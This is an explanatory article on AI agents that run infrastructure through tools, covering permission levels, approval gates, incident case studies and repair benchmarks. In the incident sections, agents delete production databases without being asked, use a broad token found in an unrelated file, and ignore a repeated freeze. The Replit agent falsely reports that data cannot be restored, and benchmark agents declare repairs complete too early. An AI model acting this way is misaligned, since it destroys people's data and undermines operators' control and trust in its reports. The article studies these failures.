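# AI agents as operators of critical infrastructure: designing tools that limit, reveal and survive failure

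## What does it mean for an AI agent to operate infrastructure through tools?

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it decides the task is done. A language model on its own produces only text, so it needs tools to read a database or restart a server. Tools are software functions that the model can call to read or change something outside itself. Cloud companies now sell such agents to run large computer systems, and at least one grid operator and one telephone company have connected agents to their own systems.

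United States law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Familiar examples are power grids, waterworks and telephone networks. Cloud computing, the rental of computers and software in a supplier's data centres, also belongs on the list because so many of these systems now depend on it. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 includes cloud providers in its sectors of high criticality. An engineer at United Airlines says on the customer page of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that the airline carries more than 500,000 passengers a day and runs over 500 AWS accounts and 20,000 small cloud programs. A wrong setting in one of those programs could strand travellers.

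### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an airline's booking service has run out of database connections. A database accepts only so many connections at once, so the service keeps a fixed pool of them open and lends one to each incoming request. If the pool is too small, or if faulty code fails to return connections, new requests wait in a queue and then time out. An exhausted pool is an ordinary fault, which AWS lists among the problems engineers are called out to fix in the hours after a move to a new database.

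An alarm starts the agent. The harness, the program around the model, sends the model the alarm text and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives the schema but never the tool's code. The model then returns a structured request containing a tool's name, such as `get_pool_status`, and an argument, such as `service: "booking"`.

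The model's request has no effect until the harness extracts it from the output, applies the operator's permissions and runs the function. The monitoring service might return figures showing that 100 of the 100 connections in the pool are in use and 340 requests are waiting. The harness adds these figures to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model might next request a log search, which shows that a software version installed an hour earlier opens connections and never closes them. It then calls a tool that restores the previous version. This call changes something in the outside world, but the model still receives only text in return. "Rollback accepted" does not mean that the rollback has finished, so a sensible agent checks the pool again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another request, or when it runs into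 a length limit or a refusal.

"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes, and the safety of the arrangement depends largely on this. Each call to one of the operator's own tools passes through the operator's program, where ordinary code can refuse it. Tools that Anthropic runs on its servers, such as web search, are an exception, because the operator usually sees those calls only after they have run.

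### Reading, writing and permission

The calls that inspected the pool and the logs used read tools, which only observe a system. The rollback used a write tool, which changes the system and so has a side effect. The distinction is not exact, because a heavy query can slow a database that is already struggling, but suppliers build their products around it. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large software services running. Its read commands run immediately, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, while its write commands can restart, reconfigure or create almost anything in a customer's account.

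Whether a call succeeds depends on credentials, the keys, tokens or roles that a service uses to identify a caller and grant it access. The harness or the tool normally holds them. An agent with an administrator's credentials can delete the booking database even if its written instructions forbid it. Read-only credentials prevent this, whatever mistakes the agent makes. Microsoft's agent can run any command that Azure's command-line program offers, so its limits depend mostly on its credentials. AWS restricts its agent more tightly. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a report of a test by the cloud consultancy Classmethod, describes a role that sets only the upper limit of what the agent may do. Each approved operation runs with only the permissions it needs. When the tester tried to open a virtual firewall to incoming traffic, an operation outside AWS's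 list, the system blocked it.

Someone also has to write the code that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for this connection. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that every new data source had previously needed its own custom code. Under MCP, a server offers tools and a client inside the harness lists and calls them, so one pool-status tool can serve many models. If a request is malformed, the server returns a protocol error, which models seldom manage to repair. If a value is out of range or an operation fails, the server returns an execution error with text that the model can use to correct its arguments and try again.

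The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made each request self-contained, so a server no longer has to remember earlier exchanges. Each request also carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse it without reading the rest of the message. The protocol's main libraries are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, which shows wide adoption among developers. The figure doesn't measure how many agents are in use, because automated software builds also download the libraries.

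The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how applications send tool calls but doesn't require anyone to approve them. Under the specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, so an application can comply without asking anyone.

### Production software and physical plant

The booking service runs in production, the live system that real users depend on. Engineers have some protection against failures in production software. They can test a change on a copy first, run several instances so that the service keeps working if one fails, and often return to an earlier version within minutes.

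Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as grids, waterworks and factories. A command there opens a breaker or a valve, and the laws of physics determine what happens next. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) lists the constraints a power system must satisfy at every moment: Kirchhoff's laws, which govern current and voltage in a circuit; the heat limits of lines; the permitted voltage range; and how fast generators can change their output. An overlooked violation can damage equipment or black out customers, and a burnt-out transformer can't be restored to an earlier version as software can.

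Much of a utility's software falls between these two categories. A maintenance planning program does not operate breakers, but people in the control room act on what it shows them. The distinction matters when a supplier announces that an agent is "in the control room", because this could mean an agent that reads planning data or one that could switch a line.

### Three levels of authority

An agent may advise, act after approval, or act alone. An agent that advises has only read tools, and a person carries out any change. An agent that acts after approval prepares the exact write call, and the harness holds it until a person approves it. An agent that acts alone makes write calls within its permissions, and people learn of them afterwards.

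Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, draw a finer ladder and define each rung formally:

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

Here $T_k^{\text{read}}$ and $T_k^{\text{write}}$ are the read and write tools that an agent on rung $k$ may call, and $G_k$ is the set of gates that it cannot bypass. A gate is a check outside the model that determines whether a proposed action goes ahead, such as a policy rule, a human approval or a trial on a small part of the system. The definition does not include the model's ability, so two agents built on the same model can be on different rungs, and better performance alone does not move an agent up. Bilal and colleagues also separate the power to draft a change from the power to apply it, which is how most products now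 on sale separate advice from action.

Microsoft offers all three levels as settings, named ReadOnly, Review and Autonomous. In Review mode, an engineer might see a proposal to restart a named application, a warning of a 30- to 60-second interruption, and buttons to approve or deny the restart. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents. It also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the patterns they consistently approve.

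Microsoft calls Review the default mode, and a new agent starts there, but the same page gives Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks, the two ways the agent starts work with no person present. Even in Review mode, the agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. It can send emails and chat messages without approval unless the customer adds further controls. The same agent can therefore need approval to use some tools but not others, which a single label for the whole product doesn't show.

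### Where agents are at work

In cloud operations, the named customers describe agents that give advice. AWS sells a competitor to Microsoft's product, the AWS Ops Agent, which until recently was called DevOps Agent. On its customer page, United Airlines, T-Mobile and the bank Capital One all describe using it to find the cause of a fault. Western Governors University does too, and reports that its engineers traced one disruption in 28 minutes instead of the expected two hours. AWS chose these testimonials, and none of them includes a rate of wrong diagnoses. They are consistent with a figure for queries, which are read calls, from the monitoring company Honeycomb. Its director of AI strategy reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its customers run each month.

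Agents that act after approval are newer. AWS's *Document history* lists the guide to operator-directed actions under 25 August 2026, and the guide to repair plans that run one stage at a time under 2 December 2026. The agent proposes an operation, its target and the steps for reversing it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve." Microsoft already sells the autonomous level, but its description of the modes doesn't include the number of customers who have turned it on in production.

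The best-documented case on a power grid is the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of power stations and lines must ask before they take equipment out of service, and CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages every day. Analysts need about 40 hours to review each day of outages. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that a set of agents now analyses the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night, flags anomalies and answers questions about procedures with citations. Reviewers keep the final authority. Some of the agents are labelled "autonomous", which here means that an event can start them. Khuhro lists their functions as analysis, monitoring and advice, and does not include switching equipment.

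Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, which built the system, and the account gives speeds but no error rates. When the audience at an engineering conference asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel suggested comparing the model with classical methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, which covers an earlier stage of the project, likewise describes agents that automate analyses and make recommendations to operators. Practice at one large grid operator does not establish what others do.

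The clearest claimed examples of agents that act are in telecommunications. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which went live in Germany in November 2025, watches the radio access network, the masts and base stations that connect mobile phones. In its first month, Deutsche Telekom states, the agent "autonomously triggered over 100 remediation actions" around Christmas markets, where crowds overload the nearest masts. It is less clear how much authority the agent had. In its launch statement, the company described the agent as monitoring the network and "assisting in troubleshooting", while BTW Media's *Deutsche Telekom launches AI RAN Guardian Agent* describes a component that carries out "approved recommendations". RAN Guardian would be at the middle level if an engineer approves each action, and at the top level if approval comes from a rule that engineers agreed in advance.

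The documented use at nuclear plants is much more modest. Diablo Canyon in California installed a generative AI system called Neutron Enterprise, which World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) reported as the first on site at a US nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) found that it was used to help workers search millions of pages of regulations and technical reports, though some lawmakers and AI experts already wanted more guardrails against wider use. The supplier has since announced an assistant for the whole US fleet, which World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* also describes as a tool for finding records. None of these accounts describes a write tool connected to a reactor or its supporting plant, but they cover only one supplier's products.

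Advice is therefore the level with the best evidence of real use. Cloud vendors sell products for both approved action and action without prior approval, and the latter may also be happening in one German mobile network. Most of this evidence comes from vendors, and it lacks the most important numbers: how many write calls agents have made in production, how many a person refused, and how many did harm. Bilal and colleagues, who searched the research literature to the end of August 2026, found comparatively strong evidence for read-only help and for diagnosis with tools, but much less complete evidence as systems approach changing a configuration or running unattended.

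### A decision-maker without guarantees

Caution about write tools has a technical basis. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece, or token, comes from a probability distribution conditioned on everything before it. For a sequence of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the model defines

$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

A tool call is a sequence of tokens like any other. Training makes suitable calls likely, and in current models very likely, but nothing in the formula rules out an unsuitable one. Rojas and colleagues point out that next-token prediction does not enforce Kirchhoff's laws in a power grid, and that a model writes a wrong voltage as fluently as a right one, so an operator cannot tell them apart by reading. Choosing tokens without randomness would not rule out unsuitable calls, because a slightly different log entry could still lead to a different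 action.

Conventional control software also has faults, but its behaviour is largely deterministic and follows logic that engineers can inspect and test. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) contrast such software with agents, which can fail through a reasoning mistake while every component runs normally. In one of their examples, an agent stops looking for the cause of a fault too early, even though none of its steps shows an abnormality.

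Human operators are not deterministic either, and the industry has never relied on them to be. It uses permissions, interlocks and second signatures, and network engineers have long had programs that check whether a proposed change would cut off part of the network. Rojas and colleagues apply the same thinking to agents. In their design, the model interprets the request and selects the tools, a trusted solver computes every physical quantity, and a gate checks the result against the grid's limits before anyone sees it. In tests on 39 simulated grids with faults, the design reduced the total number of limit violations by 52.3% but fully repaired only 17 cases. Such a gate can stop a result that fails its checks from being presented as a solution, but it can't find a solution itself or catch problems its checks don't cover.

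The same holds for the booking service. When the pool is exhausted, the model may choose a rollback one time and a restart the next, and no one can promise that it will choose well. But an operator can limit what the model's choices can do, for instance by making the rollback tool accept only versions that have run before, or by giving the agent credentials that reach only the booking service. Ordinary code enforces these limits whichever action the model chooses.

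## What has gone wrong when agents and other automation changed live systems?

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The agent used credentials that allowed more than its task required. The company's founder and its hosting provider both published accounts, so this is one of the better-documented failures of an agent on a live system.

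### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor, a coding program, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A day later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a hosted service keeps its data. To do this it needed a token for Railway, the hosting company, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

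PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent included it in a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, through which other programs send Railway instructions. The token was valid, so Railway's software deleted the volume, which turned out to be the production one. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume, according to Crane.

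Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It later wrote that it had guessed the call would affect only staging, but an explanation produced after the event is weak evidence of the cause.

Crane alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the managers still could not say whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old copy of its data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

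Reports differ on how much data PocketOS eventually recovered. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported that "significant data gaps persist", and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which describes the situation before Railway found another copy. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer is back "with all their data". It adds that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups even if a customer has not set up any.

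Full recovery is therefore the most likely outcome, since Crane had contacted lawyers two days before and had little reason to flatter Railway. But neither side has published a count of the restored records, and recovery could not undo the weekend's disruption.

Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake. A volume deleted through its dashboard, the web page where people manage their services, stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had used the same API request to resolve a conflict between two volumes and had deleted the wrong one, as the support request *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) describes. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee quoted the API documentation to confirm that such deletions were immediate and permanent. When Crane reported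 the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", although the API documentation described this behaviour. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens restricted to a workspace or a project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token in the menus produced the broadest kind.

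### Two more lost databases

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent deleted a production database on Replit, a service that builds and hosts software from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the freeze depended on the model following his written instructions.

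The agent could reach live data because Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr accepts some of the fault for never suspecting this. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it, as Fortune (2025) reported. The records were real, but Lemkin described the app as a demonstration, so the harm was mostly lost working time.

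Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. The agent now edits the development database, according to Replit's documentation. But when the user publishes the app, Replit applies any changes in the database's structure to production, including deleted tables and columns. A mistaken deletion can therefore still reach live data, but only after the user publishes the app.

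In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure unattended. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database toolkit, that needs the address of a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties at the start of every run. The agent supplied the live database's address instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

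Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, recounts that after a few minutes the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Abdelwahab, by contrast, writes that an agent that makes a mistake "tends to keep going". Replit's agent had given its user false information at the same point. Prompt and accurate reporting helps recovery, but neither developer could count on it.

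### Kiro and the AWS interruption of December 2025

The case closest to critical infrastructure is also the most disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had a 13-hour interruption to one customer system in mid-December, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

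Amazon published a rebuttal, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts of the December event conflict less than they appear to. Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and its rebuttal does not mention the reported decision to delete the environment. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which fits the employees' statement that nobody had needed a second approval. The report of the decision to delete still relies on unnamed sources, because Amazon has not published its internal review.

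The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts conflict about a second incident. The newspaper's sources described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The public record supports no more than one confirmed interruption at AWS.

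### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

Two months before the Kiro incident, AWS had a far larger failure that did not involve a language model. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day. It took ChatGPT and other services offline. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software that manages DNS addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DNS is the system that translates the name of an internet service into the numerical addresses of its machines.

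One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines each DynamoDB address should point to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that if one fails the others carry on. Before it starts applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. Suppose it was applying plan 100 (AWS does not give the real numbers). Its check had passed because the plan in force was then 99. While it retried one address after another, the Planner went on producing plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied plan 140 everywhere. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced plan 140 with plan 100 there. Meanwhile the second Enactor had begun its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. It deleted plan 100,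 which was now in use, and the address no longer pointed to any server.

The slow Enactor relied on a fact that had stopped being true. If $g$ is the number of its plan and $g_{\text{live}}(t)$ the number of the plan in force at time $t$, it checked at time $t_0$ and wrote at a later time $t_1$, but

$$g > g_{\text{live}}(t_0) \quad \text{does not imply} \quad g > g_{\text{live}}(t_1).$$

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. An agent can make the same error if it reads a system's state, deliberates for a minute and then acts on what it read.

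The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand. They had identified the DNS fault by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. Knock-on failures in other automation took up most of the remaining twelve hours. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its regular contact with them. It tried to re-establish contact with so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks wrongly failed healthy machines and took them out of service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

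AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. Such a fix is possible when the fault lies in a particular piece of logic. In the December interruption there was no such code to correct, and the measures Amazon announced concerned people and their access.

| Case | Error of the agent or program | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted live data during a freeze, then gave false information about recovery | A separate development database; a freeze that the platform enforces |
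| AWS DNS, October 2025 | Wrote an old plan over a newer one, then deleted the plan in use | A fresh check at the moment of writing; a rule against deleting the plan in force |
| Kiro, December 2025 (reported) | Deleted and recreated a live environment | Narrower permissions; a second person's approval |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live volume to fix a fault in a test system | A token limited to its purpose; a delay on API deletions |
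| Personal website, July 2026 | Gave the live database's address as that of a disposable copy | A test database; a tool that needs no disposable copy |

### Model, user or platform?

The people involved in these cases blame different parties, and most of them have something to sell or defend. Amazon, which markets Kiro, blames the user's access settings. Crane, whose company had left a powerful token in a file, blames Cursor and Railway and leaves the model's share of the blame for later. Abdelwahab describes an agent whose interpretation of its task drifted, but also admits gaps in Railway's API and token menus. Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such losses "tool failures". He is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, and he concedes that older versions recommended a command that wipes the database. Tom's Hardware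 had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported PocketOS's recovery.

The disagreement is partly about what "cause" means. PocketOS would have kept its database running if the agent had not sent the request, if the token had covered only domains, or if the API had delayed the deletion. The request, the token's broader permissions and the lack of a delay were all necessary for the loss, so blaming one does not excuse the others. The practical question is which of them someone could have changed beforehand, and how much money or effort that would have taken.

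Amazon argues that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool" or with a manual action. The deletion of the wrong volume by a Railway customer on 13 April supports this, since the post about it describes the mistake as the customer's own. A delay on API deletions would have helped both that customer and PocketOS. A limit in the platform also applies to every model and every user, whereas the instructions to Replit's agent failed even though they were repeated eleven times. These are good reasons to repair the platform first.

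But Amazon's argument shows only that a person could make the same mistake, not how often one would. An engineer who met a credential mismatch in a test system might well have asked a colleague. The PocketOS agent instead searched unrelated files for a token and used it for a purpose nobody had approved. The platform determined how much damage the request could do, but the request came from the model's choice of action. Better models should make such choices less often, and a supplier that blames only the customer's settings has less reason to improve the model.

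The official description of an incident can also change. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and AI was not the cause.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Anyone deciding whether to give an agent write tools would like to know how often such tools do harm. Collections of incidents cannot answer this. Let $N$ be the number of write calls that agents make in production, $h$ the share that do serious harm, and $r$ the share of harmful calls that become public and reach the collector. The expected number of cases in the collection is

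$$C = N \times h \times r.$$

Only $C$, the number of public cases, is known. The security company Cyera has published a count of 188. Two invented examples show how widely the rate of harm could vary with that count. If agents had made ten million write calls and one harmful call in a hundred had become public, about one call in 530 would have done harm. If they had made a billion calls and half of the harmful ones had become public, the rate would be about one in 2.7 million. Nobody outside the companies concerned can say which example is closer to the truth.

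Publicly known incidents are also a biased sample. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant impact on customers. The October outage met that standard. The Cost Explorer interruption became public because employees talked to a newspaper. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on 13 April left a support thread, while the agent that made the same request eleven days later drew worldwide coverage. Agents' mistakes are newsworthy at present, which makes them more likely than people's mistakes to be reported. But companies also have reasons to keep their own failures quiet, which reduces the number of agents' mistakes on the public record.

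The count of 188 comes from *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), which describes them as cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. The count is useful for finding individual cases, but not as a measurement. Its three categories add up to 218, and some of the examples are complaints by single users of a coding agent. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* also states that PocketOS lost some data permanently, and it repeats the claim of two AWS outages without mentioning Amazon's denial. Cyera, which produced the count, sells protection against this kind of harm.

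They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If that explanation is right, $N$ grew, and the rise isn't evidence that any given call became more dangerous. More press attention would have raised $r$ and produced the same rise.

Entries in such collections can also go out of date. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" but does not mention the recovery. The AI Incident Database records that Railway helped to recover the data.

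A fair comparison would require knowing how many changes agents and people each made under similar permissions, and how many of each went wrong. Amazon makes both kinds of change at great scale, so it is better placed than any outsider to make that comparison. It told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither its reported comments nor its rebuttal includes any figures.

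## How well do current agents repair live systems, and how do they fail?

Tests can measure how often agents change a system without doing harm, which can't be learned from public incidents. Researchers set up a working system, deliberately cause a fault, let an agent try to repair it, and count the results over many attempts. In one of the most thorough tests, the best agent repaired about six in ten faults. Many of the failures came after the agent had made the right change.

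### A test with two gates

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten pairings of a model and a harness on 20 repair tasks. The results, published in October, cover 3,000 trials. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each level of reasoning effort its model offers.

The tasks use three applications: the online shop software Saleor, a business administration package from Frappe, and a workplace chat service that the researchers built to resemble Slack. All of them run on Kubernetes, software that starts programs on a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts them when they fail. The chat application has 45 services. Simulated users keep sending requests while the agent works. One recurring fault is too small a pool of database connections, much like the one in the booking example. The agent has one hour, with read-only access to measurements and logs and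 a narrow set of repair tools.

Fu and colleagues score each repair with two "gates", which are checks made after the agent has finished. Unlike the gates described earlier, they do not hold back any action. For the outcome gate, simulated traffic continues for three minutes without the agent, while a program compares response times, errors and the share of requests served with those of a healthy system. For the safety gate, the program tests whether the repair holds by restarting the affected service or repeating the fault's trigger. It also checks that protected data are intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. Ordinary code does all the scoring. On every task, a scripted reference repair passes and doing nothing fails.

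The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its trials. Averaged over all levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0%, and the weakest model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, passed 25.6%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%, so its lead over Opus 5.5 may be due to chance. Its successes were also uneven, with an estimated 41% probability of passing the same task three times in a row.

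Of the 3,000 trials, 2,129 passed the outcome gate, but only 1,139 also passed the safety gate. A test that checked only whether the service was healthy again would have given a pass rate of 71% instead of 38%.

### Stopping before the work is done

Fu and colleagues know which changes make up the correct repair for each task. Agents made all of those changes in 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records, but only 966 of the 1,638 (59%) passed. The other 672 account for about a third of all failures in these records.

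In 340 of the 672 trials, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was still under way when the agent declared success. More often the agent never cleared the damage the fault had already done, such as duplicated records or a backlog of requests. In another 329 trials the agent failed a safety check. The most common reason, in 145 trials, was that it had moved a database maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38 trials it had corrected the connection pool and then raised it past its upper limit.

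The counts for all failures show similar problems. They overlap, because one trial can fail in several ways.

| Failure in Incident-Arena | Failed trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or its damage still present | 809 | A connection pool is still too small, or duplicate records remain |
| Repair did not last | 782 | The change disappears when the service restarts |
| Success declared too early | 756 | The service is still outside its normal limits under traffic |
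| Forbidden change | 448 | The agent alters a setting in an unrelated part of the system |
| No declaration | 317 | The agent runs out of time or steps |

The table covers 1,948 failures, 87 more than the gate results imply. Its counts may therefore be inexact, but the difference is too small to change their order of magnitude.

Tasks with more than one fault produced the clearest cases of stopping too early. In 595 trials the agent made only part of the necessary repair. It declared 549 of these complete, and only 15 passed.

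Fu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is knowing when to stop, and they recommend checking a repair under load and then leaving it alone. After a complete repair, agents that changed nothing more passed 69.6% of the time, against 53.0% for those that kept making changes. Agents that declared success within two minutes passed 71.7% of the time, against 18.6% for those that took ten minutes or more. This does not prove that staying longer causes failure, because agents have good reason to keep working when they see that a service is still failing. The difference persists among trials of the same task, so it isn't only due to some tasks being harder than others, but the longer trials may still include more repairs that were already going badly.

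More reasoning improved results only slightly. Across the eight models that offer the same five levels of reasoning effort, the average pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, and the 95% interval for that gain includes zero. The average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38.

An agent's report of success can be honest but wrong. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues changed one task so that a hidden program reintroduced the database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a trial write that succeeded in the moment before the fault returned.

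*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency on different systems. It gave 18 pairings of model and harness three attempts at each of 12 tasks, which include repairing storage clusters and databases and restoring power to a physical server. The best pairing, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). Across all pairings, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, but only 38.9% of those on cleaning up.

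The figure for cleaning up comes from only two tasks, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. One task reproduces an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a registry and users could not get their data. Many agents restored access, but only one of the 54 recorded attempts closed the incident marker. The next shift would have found an open incident on a working system. Other agents trusted a status field marked "approved" and never compared the keys behind it.

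### From diagnosis to action

Agents can find the cause of a fault and fail to repair it, or repair a fault without finding its cause. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored diagnosis and repair separately on 90 problems in live Kubernetes clusters. Across four pairings of agent and model, correct diagnoses ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% and successful repairs from 40.4% to 78.5%.

If $D$ is a correct diagnosis and $M$ a successful repair, the repair rate divides into two parts:

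$$P(M) = P(M \mid D)\,P(D) + P(M \mid \neg D)\,P(\neg D).$$

The highest repair rate belongs to Stratus, an agent built for this work, which undoes failed attempts and tries again. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and diagnosed 61.5% of the problems correctly. It repaired 89.2% of the problems it had diagnosed correctly and 61.5% of the others (the two figures of 61.5% are a coincidence). The sum is

$$0.892 \times 0.615 + 0.615 \times 0.385 \approx 0.549 + 0.237 \approx 0.785.$$

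About 30% of Stratus's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. In some cases the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work. In others it noticed that the fault persisted and tried something else. It averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. On a test cluster the extra attempts only took time, but in production each one is another change to a system that people are using.

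Clark and colleagues also added background noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. Noise made diagnosis worse for every pairing, by about ten percentage points for three and two for the fourth. The agents tended to treat the first anomaly they found as the cause, and some then dismissed evidence of the real fault because it did not fit. The repair rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, but changed by less than two points for the other three pairings.

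Unfamiliar faults were harder. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right 60.8% of the time on problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the time on 13 new problems, which include failing disks and overloads that persist after their trigger has gone. When a disk returned occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the fault to the application in every run and never proposed examining the disk. However, the figures for the new problems are unstable. Claude Code did better on them with noise than without, which is hard to explain except by chance.

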